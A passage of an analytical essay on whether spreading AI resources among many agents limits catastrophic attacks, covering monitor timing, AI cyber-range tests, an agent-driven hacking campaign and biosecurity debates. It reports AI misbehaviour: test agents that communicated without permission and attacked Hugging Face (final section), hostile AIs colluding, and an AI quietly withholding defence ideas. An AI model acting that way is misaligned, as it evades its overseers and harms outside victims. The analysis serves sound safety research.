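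Monitors need to be fast as well as accurate. Nagaraj and Lee imagine a trading agent that starts building an unauthorised position and will reach its limit in 20 seconds. Monitors that check it ten times a second detect the problem after about 3.5 seconds, in time to intervene. If they checked every 30 seconds, the agent could pass the limit before the next check.

Monitors may have no time to act when a harm is instant and irreversible, as when an agent sends a payment. According to Nagaraj and Lee, better detection leads an attacker with a fixed amount of effort to shift more of it to such harms. Defenders could then face fewer attacks they can stop and more they can't. The defense that still works is to deny the agent the ability in advance, for instance by never authorizing a customer-service agent to make payments.

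This conclusion follows partly from the model's assumptions that the irreversible event comes without warning and that nothing the monitors do affects its timing. In practice, an attacker may need weeks of preparation, which defenders could detect. The model's numbers are also illustrative rather than measured from real systems.

The paper also gives a reason to expect many separate defenders to do too little. A company that removes a dangerous ability from its agents protects both itself and everyone its agents might infect, but it considers only its own benefit when deciding how much to spend. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the shortfall grows with the harm that can spread from one company to others. Dividing power among more owners could therefore weaken the common defence even if every owner acts sensibly.

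### Finding flaws and fixing them

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. The organisations could use it only for defence. The programme, Project Glasswing, was close to an experiment because it gave some defenders a much better tool than everyone else had.

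Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 of these organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they published, relative to the Chinese firms, and published about two and a half times as many high-impact ones. Their own staff found about 4 of the published flaws per firm each month before they had the model, and 32 afterwards.

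Outside researchers who look for flaws and sell them to software companies had no access to the model. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there, compared with researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Giving a few firms a better tool therefore probably helped protect other firms too, though no one planned this.

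The effect on attackers is harder to judge. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, mainly among flaws that attackers were already using at publication. But Mosk also found that the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a firm publishes more than twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share falls by more than half. The result is good evidence that publishing thousands of extra flaws did not help attackers in the first few months, but weaker evidence that attackers now find fewer flaws.

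Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Mosk found no sign that the firms had become slower at fixing flaws reported by outsiders. But Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still unpublished, while the 13 firms were publishing only about 470 more a month than before. At that extra rate, publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months. Mosk suggests that fixing may be the bottleneck for unpublished flaws.

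Several mathematical models from 2026 treat cyber defense as a queue. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), new flaws keep arriving and defenders fix them. If AI makes both sides four times as fast, the typical number of open flaws doesn't change, because flaws arrive and leave four times as quickly. If only the attackers speed up, the number rises substantially. Equal improvements have a different effect in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model because it has a fixed stock of flaws, which defenders can exhaust. Which model is more accurate depends on whether AI helps people write secure code faster than it helps them write more code.

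*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that discovering flaws and repairing them are separate bottlenecks, so a defender who greatly improves one may still lose because of the other. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company whose systems depend on one another and concludes that faster discovery alone is not enough. In that model, a backlog of known but unfixed flaws makes it easier for a break-in to spread between systems. The paper recommends faster repairs and fewer connections between systems.

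Customers must also install a software company's repair before it protects them, and Mosk's data cannot show whether they did. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that organisations with little money and old systems face attackers using AI but cannot use AI defences. It makes the same point about whole countries cut off from the best models by high prices, poor infrastructure or another state's export rules. In a world of many agents, the average defender could be very good while thousands of hospitals and town councils remain easy targets.

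In the *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026), Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged it uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in software. The Glasswing results favour defenders, but they come from a special case in which the defenders had a better model than the attackers.

### A head start for the richest

Defenders might get such a head start again. In Pilz, Heim and Brown's model of falling training costs, the largest investors usually develop a new capability first, so they can use it to look for weaknesses before smaller actors have anything comparable. Pilz and colleagues add that large investors may keep an advantage even after AI reaches a ceiling on some task and everyone's models are equally good, because they can run more copies and run them faster.

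This is an argument for unequal shares. If every agent had the same budget, they would all reach a dangerous capability at about the same time, and no defender would have months to prepare. Dividing resources equally to guard against the strongest agents would also remove the protection those agents can provide. The nine cooperating defenders avoid this problem only because they can combine their efforts. Training an advanced model may be harder to divide among agents than searching for flaws.

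Defenders also lose their head start if a dangerous capability first appears in a cheap model. Pilz and colleagues expect most such capabilities to come from expensive general-purpose models, but they mention specialised biology tools as an exception. Training AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the language model GPT-3. In some fields, having a better model may not be enough. A very capable protein model, for example, might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

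Another objection is that defenders have to obey laws that attackers ignore. A hospital can't install an untested AI tool on the equipment that keeps patients alive. Bengio and colleagues note that defenders have difficulty adopting AI tools in critical sectors because there are no standard ways to check the tools' quality, a constraint attackers don't face. Scientists who study how much AI helps with biological weapons also risk breaking national security laws or international treaties, so they often test AI on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

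Laws can also prevent defenders from cooperating. According to Mosk, Chinese rules require companies to report software flaws to a government ministry and restrict what they share with foreign organisations. In the example with ten flaws, a rule that kept nine defenders from sharing would raise the attacker's expected finds from 0.1 to 0.9.

But defenders also gain a lot from the law. They can buy computing power openly, sign contracts with one another and ask a court to shut down an attacker's servers. An attacker has to hide, which makes it harder to build anything large. The legal limits on defenders probably matter most when an attack is quick and needs few resources, since the attacker may finish before a court or regulator can act.

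### Protection against a pandemic

Defenders may be weakest in biology. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. They also report that some experts still see major obstacles for novices, who would need equipment, controlled materials and skill in complex procedures. Possible defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling vaccines, but there is little evidence about how well these would work against threats that involve AI.

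Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more optimistic. In July 2025 he published a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others about the arrival of superhuman AI. In the worse of its two endings, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay with critical notes in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

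Buterin accepts the scenario's fast progress for the sake of argument, but objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though the scenario also has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors in people's buildings.

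Buterin estimates that such measures could reduce the spread of airborne diseases 10- to 20-fold. Cleaner air would cut transmission fourfold, immediately telling people they are infected so that they can stay home would cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune system would cut it by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. He says this would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

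That is only just true for measles. Epidemiologists commonly estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut would reduce that number to between 0.7 and 1, so the outbreak would die out or barely continue. A tenfold cut would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, so the disease would keep spreading. Buterin's three factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each works as well alongside the other two as it does alone.

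The measures would also have to be in place almost everywhere. If a tenth of all transmission happened in places without them, the 18-fold cut would shrink to less than sevenfold. If half did, it would shrink to less than twofold. Viliam, a commenter on the repost, doubts that even 1 per cent of people would prepare this way.

However, if enough people adopt it, clean air works against all would-be attackers at once, including those nobody has detected, whereas guards have to catch every one. It doesn't have to prevent every infection, as long as each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. It might therefore protect people from airborne diseases even if millions of small agents had the means to start an outbreak.

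Buterin argues that defence should focus more on protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep") and less on catching every attacker ("hunt down all the wolves"). A single power that watched everyone could catch attackers, but he thinks this would not work in a world without such a power, and a hostile AI might take over the surveillance system. Kokotajlo replies that protecting every potential victim is not always practical. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, for example, because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. He would choose between the two approaches case by case.

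Buterin accepts that a war fought with biological weapons would still be extremely dangerous and that humans might not win it easily. But he thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. That risk would do little to deter the "apocalyptic residual", the actors who would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer badly for it.

In software, Buterin expects defenders to win eventually, because developers will be able to use AI to find all the serious flaws before they release a program. This corresponds to the bottom row of the table for ten flaws. He accepts that in the short term, an attacker with exclusive access to a superintelligent tool would find many flaws. Against manipulation, he suggests giving people AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. Such an AI could still be a useful adviser even if it were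 somewhat weaker than the AI trying to persuade its owner.

### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly superintelligence and its company could defeat any particular plan of attack with careful preparation. His main objection is that there may be no friendly superintelligence. He expects the leading companies to merge with their rivals or drive them out of business, so the AIs that are supposed to build the defences would be the same ones planning the attack. They could fund many impressive safety projects while quietly neglecting the few that would stop them. The public would find it hard to tell this from an honest disagreement about priorities.

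In a comment, Tom Davidson suggests a way for a company to test whether its AI is holding back ideas for defence. The company could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence that it was holding back. The test works only while humans can still recognise the best ideas, and Davidson doubts that a company would go to so much trouble.

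They also disagree about how far behind a defender can be and still stop an attacker. Kokotajlo fears that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than that. Davidson thinks six months might matter little if spreading new physical infrastructure and taking over would both take years. A defender has time to catch up when the attacker has to build factories first, but a six-month lag could be fatal if the attack needs only software or a single laboratory.

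More companies might not solve the problem. Another commenter, abramdemski, points out that even hundreds or thousands of AI companies would train their models with similar methods on similar data. In Nagaraj and Lee's terms, the correlation between the defenders would be high.

Several hostile AIs might also join forces, if they could trust one another. In the same discussion, Davidson argues that humans could offer one of them a reward for informing on the others, and use courts and contracts to make the offer believable. The obligation to obey the law, which slows defenders down, would then help them recruit informants. Lukas Finnveden thinks the AIs might arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after a takeover, so that none had to rely on promises. He also doubts humans would offer an ambitious AI a large enough reward.

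Kokotajlo and Buterin agree that it is becoming riskier to treat open-source AI as simply bad. Buterin's reason is that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets so far ahead that nobody else can keep up. But publishing the best models would give them to attackers immediately, and the Glasswing firms fixed many of their flaws while attackers did not have the model that found them. Giving some defenders access first and everyone else access later would preserve some of the benefits of both openness and a head start, provided that the defenders use the time to make repairs and that the company with the model is not itself the danger.

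## What have AI agents with small budgets been able to do?

Nobody knows the threshold cost *c* of most catastrophes, but testers can now measure how much an AI agent has to spend to do a much smaller harm, taking over a company's computer network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before and after their release, builds simulated networks called *cyber ranges*. AISI gives an agent a goal, such as gaining control of part of the network, and records how far the agent gets, how long it takes and how much the attempt costs.

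### A network for $168

The hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak route in earlier ranges for the agents to find. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold for a lot longer than it did.

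Three OpenAI models tried it. The table shows how they did, with median times and costs from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The agents received only the goal. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. A bakery agent with a budget of $2,000 a month could pay for almost twelve median runs.

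It could not buy them on the open market, though, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit the models' help with hacking in public use. The test was also easier than a real attack. Zero Energy had automated defences, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them. The network was small and had no real users. A mistake in its configuration also gave the agents more access at the start than AISI intended. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the agents effectively began with an attacker's foothold already in place. The result is therefore better evidence about taking over a network from inside than about breaking in, and it doesn't show whether the agents could have avoided detection or done lasting damage.

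All 23 successes were also on the same network, so they show that the two models can reliably defeat that design but are poor evidence of what fraction of real companies' networks they could defeat. But AISI calls the results a lower bound, because better software around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance might improve them.

GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, so the success rate rose from zero to 100 per cent in less than half a year. AISI notes that the older model might have succeeded with more tokens or different instructions. AISI has measured in more detail, on easier tests, how much an agent can gain from extra spending.

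### What a larger budget buys

The Last Ones is an older range with about 20 machines and 32 steps from the first look around to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success. Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic gave to defenders in Project Glasswing, finished in 3 of 10 attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens each, and got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

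Agents got further along the 32 steps as they used more tokens, but AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the range with a budget below 30 million. An attacker who needed full control would have gained nothing by stopping at 20 million tokens, though one who wanted only a few files from an early machine might have got them with far fewer.

On shorter tasks that each test one skill, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found a smoother pattern, in which the average success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. The success rate therefore rises much more slowly than the budget. *CyberGym-E2E*, a benchmark built from real software, shows a similar slowdown, as do estimates of the longest task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time.

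| What testers measured | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Growth in budget | Growth in result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of Claude Opus 4.5 on CyberGym-E2E | 11.0% at $5 a task | 19.2% at $10 a task | 2-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Longest cyber task, one recent model | 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens | 4 hours at 50 million | 20-fold | 6-fold |
| Longest cyber task, best models | 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens | 14 hours at 50 million | 20-fold | 7-fold |

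If success grows more slowly than the budget, an attacker would seem to do best by splitting the budget among many small attempts. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. The larger budget would also be enough for 25 of the small attempts. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^25, or 72 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the single large attempt.

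But a 5 per cent average could mean that the model solves every task one time in 20, so repeated attempts help a great deal. It could also mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest, so 25 small attempts at a hard task achieve no more than one. The evidence mostly supports the second explanation. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) found that when an agent failed a task once, it overwhelmingly failed again without guidance, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. And about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. So the curve is smooth largely because it averages over many tasks with different thresholds, and each increase in the budget lets the agent solve a few more.

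The effect of dividing a budget among many agents depends on whether the attacker needs a particular target. If any target will do, harm rises gradually with budget, and dividing it leaves the attacker with most of its ability to do harm. An attacker who needs a particular target must have some minimum budget to succeed, so dividing the budget can stop the attack completely, but only if each agent's share is below that minimum.

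The thresholds measured so far are very low in dollars. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI's average run cost around $10 and its most expensive run less than $60. AISI finds that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would take, and that a week's work would take billions of tokens. In the median Zero Energy run, a million tokens cost about $2.30, so 3 billion would cost about $7,000, which many small businesses could afford. If the world's computing power were divided among a million agents, each could still afford a week of expert hacking, provided that it had access to a good enough model.

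Continuing to spend on the same target also becomes wasteful past a certain point. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on these measurements, recommends tracking the *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. When the budget for each attempt is tiny, the cost per success is very high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again because the extra money goes to agents that have already made a fatal mistake or met a problem they cannot solve. An attacker who still has money when the cost per success is lowest would usually gain more by spending it on new targets.

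Extra spending may not help defenders the way it helps attackers. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares a standard set of hacking challenges with a defensive exercise in which agents investigate attacks. Success at hacking rose as agents spent more money and used more tokens. In the defensive exercise, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with roughly a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek agents used, and higher spending was not a reliable sign of a better agent. Success depended on whether the agent found the right records and checked its answer. The exercise covers only one part of defence, and a larger budget may be more useful for finding flaws before an attack.

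### The same attack with a cheaper model

An attacker can also save money by choosing a cheaper model. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models whose weights anyone can download.

For takeovers as long as The Last Ones, having a better model mattered much more than having more money. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking. But on easier tasks, which Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek 28 cents, about a forty-fifth as much.

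AISI concluded that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, so the lag is a rough guide to how long a dangerous ability is available only with a company's safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the lag held, an open model that could take over a network like Zero Energy would appear between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability, and it tested only two open models for this comparison.

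### Novices in a laboratory

An agent needs only a computer to attack a simulated network. Making a dangerous pathogen also takes equipment, materials and practical skill, so researchers have tested whether AI helps beginners do hands-on laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest such test, a randomised controlled trial with 153 novices. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together represent a standard procedure in virus research. Half could use large language models (LLMs, the type of AI behind chatbots), and the other half had only the internet. The organisers registered the trial's design before it began.

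The AI made no clear difference to the main result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found that 5.2 per cent of the people with AI (about four people) completed the core of the procedure, against 6.6 per cent (about five) of those without. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

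So few people finished in either group that a trial of this size would usually miss even a doubling of the completion rate. The trial is good evidence that chatbots from mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, but weak evidence against a moderate benefit, which could still matter because a would-be attacker might need only one success.

Beginners gained much more when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer tasks that involved writing code. Novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as novices who had only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with LLMs also beat experts who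 had only the internet. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices seem not to have gotten as much from them as they could have.

Together, the trials suggest that AI has made the knowledge for biological work much easier to acquire, and the manual skill only a little easier, if at all. This fits the earlier calculation in which part of the threshold cost stays fixed while the rest falls 13-fold a year. But the trials can't show how large the fixed part is. Their participants were beginners, and a group that recruited one trained technician would already have most of the skill the beginners lacked. The models used are also now more than a year old. And the participants asked a chatbot for help, whereas an agent might hire a commercial laboratory.

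### One operator and 1,200 websites

*How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters report from October 2026, describes a real campaign with costs close to those in AISI's tests. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, was searching the web for accidentally exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source platform for running groups of AI agents. Starting around 2 October, he found about two dozen that people were using for crime, and he could watch what the agents were doing.

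The most prolific user was a Chinese-speaking hacker who had started on 25 September. The hacker gave the agents instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters and had them attack shopping and company websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. In about three weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, said some of the agents' solutions were well beyond an amateur's abilities.

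The agents appeared to run on a mixture of DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code, both commercially available. Fagerland estimated that they used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or roughly $4 for each site attempted and $50 for each success. The token cost was about one twenty-billionth of the world's annual output, though it excludes the hacker's time, any rented servers, and the work of turning access to a website into money.

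The victims who replied to Reuters described limited damage:

- Deere said it had taken remedial action and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information.
- SharkNinja said the attack had hit a separate site that held only product support information, and that it had contained the threat.
- Cummins said it was investigating a possible attack on a website that an outside supplier ran for it.

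Two smaller businesses also confirmed break-ins, and the other companies did not respond. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken. Companies have reasons to play down a breach, and three large firms may not be typical of a hundred companies. Other people Fagerland watched did more obvious harm, or tried to. One stole a large amount of credit card data, and another told agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

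The agents succeeded at about one site in 12, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy every time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because AISI used a stronger model without safeguards, started it inside the network and let it continue for many hours. The hacker used a mixture of models on strangers' websites. The companies evidently had some defences, but the hacker didn't need to break into most of the sites.

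The campaign also shows why the number of running agents is a poor guide to the number of attackers. Several agents were running at once, all pursuing one person's goal. A hundred successful break-ins of 23 hours each take 2,300 hours, and three weeks contain only 504, so on average more than four of these break-ins must have been in progress at any moment, in addition to the failed ones.

This affects the earlier calculation of how likely an attack is, because if 1,000 agents all obey one operator, a single decision to attack sets all of them in motion. Dividing computing power among a million agents gives much less protection than it seems to if a few thousand people command them. When a campaign has a single operator, arresting that operator would stop all of it. Closing the operator's account with an AI company would help less, because the agents could continue on an open model.

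### What the incident record counts

*AI Hacking Incidents*, a public database, lists 289 reported cyberattacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or were credibly suspected of using it. In some, AI only helped a human, for example by imitating an executive's voice, while in others it carried out part or all of the attack.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the attacking itself |
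|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

Over the whole period, AI ran 25 of the attacks on its own and another 67 with some human direction. It only assisted in the remaining 197.

The database grades each case by the strength of the evidence that the attackers used AI. A case is *confirmed* (146 of the 289) if the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator says the attackers used AI and has direct evidence, such as the AI company's records or the attacker's instructions to the AI. It is *strong* (110) if a credible security company or agency infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code. It is *suspected* (33) if AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's boasts.

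None of these grades measures harm. In April 2024, someone tried to deceive an employee of the password company LastPass with an imitation of its chief executive's voice. The attempt failed, but the case still counts as confirmed. The total also doesn't measure the number of victims, because each entry is one operation. A campaign against 1,200 websites would count once, as would a single fraudulent phone call.

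The database's compilers warn that they are counting published reports, which could increase even if the number of attacks did not. For example, if 800 attacks involving AI took place each year, and investigators noticed and published 10 per cent of them in 2025 and 22 per cent in 2026, the database would show 80 cases and then about 177. Interest in AI hacking rose during 2026, and security companies have a commercial reason to publicise it. For 201 of the cases, the database lists only one independent publisher.

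The record also misses attacks for other reasons. An AI company can search its own records for signs of an attack, but it has no records of a criminal who runs an open model on a private machine. Fagerland could watch the Cairn users only because they had left their systems visible, so his sample consists of careless criminals. Careful ones would be harder to find, and the most capable might never appear in any database.

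The proportion of cases in which AI did some of the attacking rose from zero in 2024 to 45 per cent in 2026. This is probably better evidence than the total, because reporting a larger fraction of every kind of attack would raise the total but not the proportion. Publishers may prefer stories about autonomous AI, which would exaggerate the increase, but AISI's tests show the same change in ability over the same period.

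### Many small break-ins or one disaster

The Reuters campaign shows that a small budget is now enough to reach many victims. To be catastrophic, a campaign would also have to harm each victim severely, or reach far more than a hundred people.

Reuters gives no figure for the cost to the victims. If it averaged $10,000 each, the hacker would have caused $1 million of damage by spending $5,000, a ratio of 200 to 1. At the same ratio, causing $1 trillion of damage would take $5 billion of AI use and 100 million victims. Harm of this kind grows roughly in proportion to the resources spent, or more slowly once the agents have used up the easy targets.

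A disaster might also depend on breaking into particular targets. The hacker needed only the weakest twelfth of 1,200 sites. Someone who had to break into ten specific systems at the same time, with an independent one-in-12 chance against each, would succeed about once in 62 billion attempts. Those odds would improve with more money and a better model, and they would improve enormously if the ten systems shared a weakness. Still, an attacker who can cheaply break into whichever company happens to be vulnerable might not be able to defeat a chosen bank or power grid for the same price.

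Some AI-driven thefts have been more serious for each victim. Claims Journal mentions two that the Israeli security company Gambit documented. In August 2026, Gambit found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used an AI coding tool to break into seven organisations. In September, it described attacks on 25 companies in which criminals stole at least 600,000 credit card records, an average of 24,000 per company. These crimes hurt many people, but the harm was far from global.

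These cases show only a lower limit on the harm agents can do with a few thousand dollars, because thieves usually aren't trying to do as much harm as they can. Someone who wants to sell stolen card numbers, for example, has a reason to leave the shop running. The record includes no catastrophe, which is some evidence that one is hard to cause on this budget, but the evidence would be stronger if many of the attackers had been trying to cause one.

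Tests can explore more harmful behavior than recorded incidents show, because a tester can give an agent a more destructive goal. AISI's range Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery, where an attack might do physical damage. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and could not complete the range. The later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. As in The Last Ones, the simulated network was small and undefended, so the result doesn't show that an agent could damage a real plant, where engineers can also intervene by hand.

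A small budget would go furthest against a dependency that many companies share, because the agent would not have to spend $50 on each company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some in widely used software and mobile systems, and its successful runs were also substantially cheaper. But it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and solved none in the most difficult class.

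## Do limits on computing power and access hold?

If a million agents each hold a millionth of the world's resources and 1 per cent of them work together, that group has 1 per cent of everything, or 10,000 times what any member has. The second premise of the argument about shares is that no agent can obtain a large share. This therefore has to be true of every group of agents that might act together, and of any agent that works alone and buys or steals more resources.

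Agents can pool enough resources to cause a catastrophe even if they cooperate badly. Suppose a catastrophe costs $10 million to cause and each agent has $1 million. Ten agents could fund it if they wasted nothing. If they wasted nine tenths of their money through duplicated work and misunderstandings, it would take 100 agents, which is only one in 10,000 in a population of a million agents.

### Four agents and a financial report

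Agents can combine skills and permissions as well as money. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and their Google DeepMind colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a "patchwork", a group of agents that pass each piece of work to whichever member has the right skill or tool. None of the agents is generally intelligent. The researchers compare such a group to a company, which can do things that none of its employees could do alone.

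Their example is a report on a company's finances:

1. Agent A takes on the job and divides it up.
2. Agent B, which can search, finds market news and the company's official filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D, which can run code, uses those figures and the news to analyse trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

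The group can do financial analysis, although no member can.

Suppose a regulator wanted to stop AI from doing financial analysis, and ruled that no agent may both read company filings and run code. All four agents would obey the rule, since C only reads and D only runs code, and they would still produce the report. An inspector who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them could produce it. Limits that apply to each agent separately don't limit what agents can do by passing results to one another.

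Testing groups instead of individuals quickly becomes impractical. If a harmful project needs four abilities and each of 1,000 agents has exactly one of them, no agent can carry out the project alone. But with 250 agents per ability, 250^4, or about 3.9 billion, different teams of four could.

The helpers don't need to share the organiser's goal, or even know it. Agent B only has to know that somebody wants some filings. Participants in a trade therefore need to agree on much less than members of a coalition aiming at takeover, who must agree on a goal and on how to divide the gains.

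Some helpers might refuse a suspicious request. If each of the 250 agents that can run code had an independent 10 per cent chance of accepting it, an organiser that kept asking would almost certainly find one that did. Similar agents can share a dangerous fault, but their similarity would help here if all 250 were copies of one model that always refused, because the organiser would then find no helpers.

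The patchwork hypothesis is still a conjecture. Tomašev and colleagues say their proposals concern a future network of agents, and the change from a loose network to a very capable group might be gradual or sudden. A better program for dividing up work could cause it suddenly. People might not notice at first, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues expect the change to come later if connecting and hiring agents stays expensive, and sooner if common standards make it almost free.

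One of their reasons, that individual agents have uneven skills, has weakened since December 2025. They noted that most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours. A single agent could now probably write the whole financial report, and the agents that took over AISI's Zero Energy network worked for a median of more than 15 hours. But an agent with every skill may still lack money, computing power or a password that others can supply, so how resources are divided matters more to the argument about shares than how skills are divided.

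### A thousand dollars each

Large groups of agents already work well when one operator directs them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two examples from mathematics. In August 2026, an Anthropic model coordinated about 60 agents that it had started, and proved a partial result related to the Riemann hypothesis. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid.

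The second project used about 130 billion output tokens, or 13 million per agent. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that the project would have cost a customer several million to about 10 million dollars, or at most about 1,000 dollars per agent. A rule that no agent could spend more than 1,000 dollars would therefore hardly have affected it. The 10,000 agents worked for up to 880,000 hours in total over 88 hours, so a single agent working at the same pace might have needed a century.

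Because all 10,000 agents worked towards one goal, they count as a single agent with a budget of up to 10 million dollars. The example is therefore consistent with the idea that small shares limit what an agent can do, but it shows that such a limit can be hard to enforce, because anyone who counted running programs would have seen 10,000 small budgets. Agents with different owners would have to find one another and have some reason to cooperate, so the example is weak evidence about them.

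### When agents cooperate without permission

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

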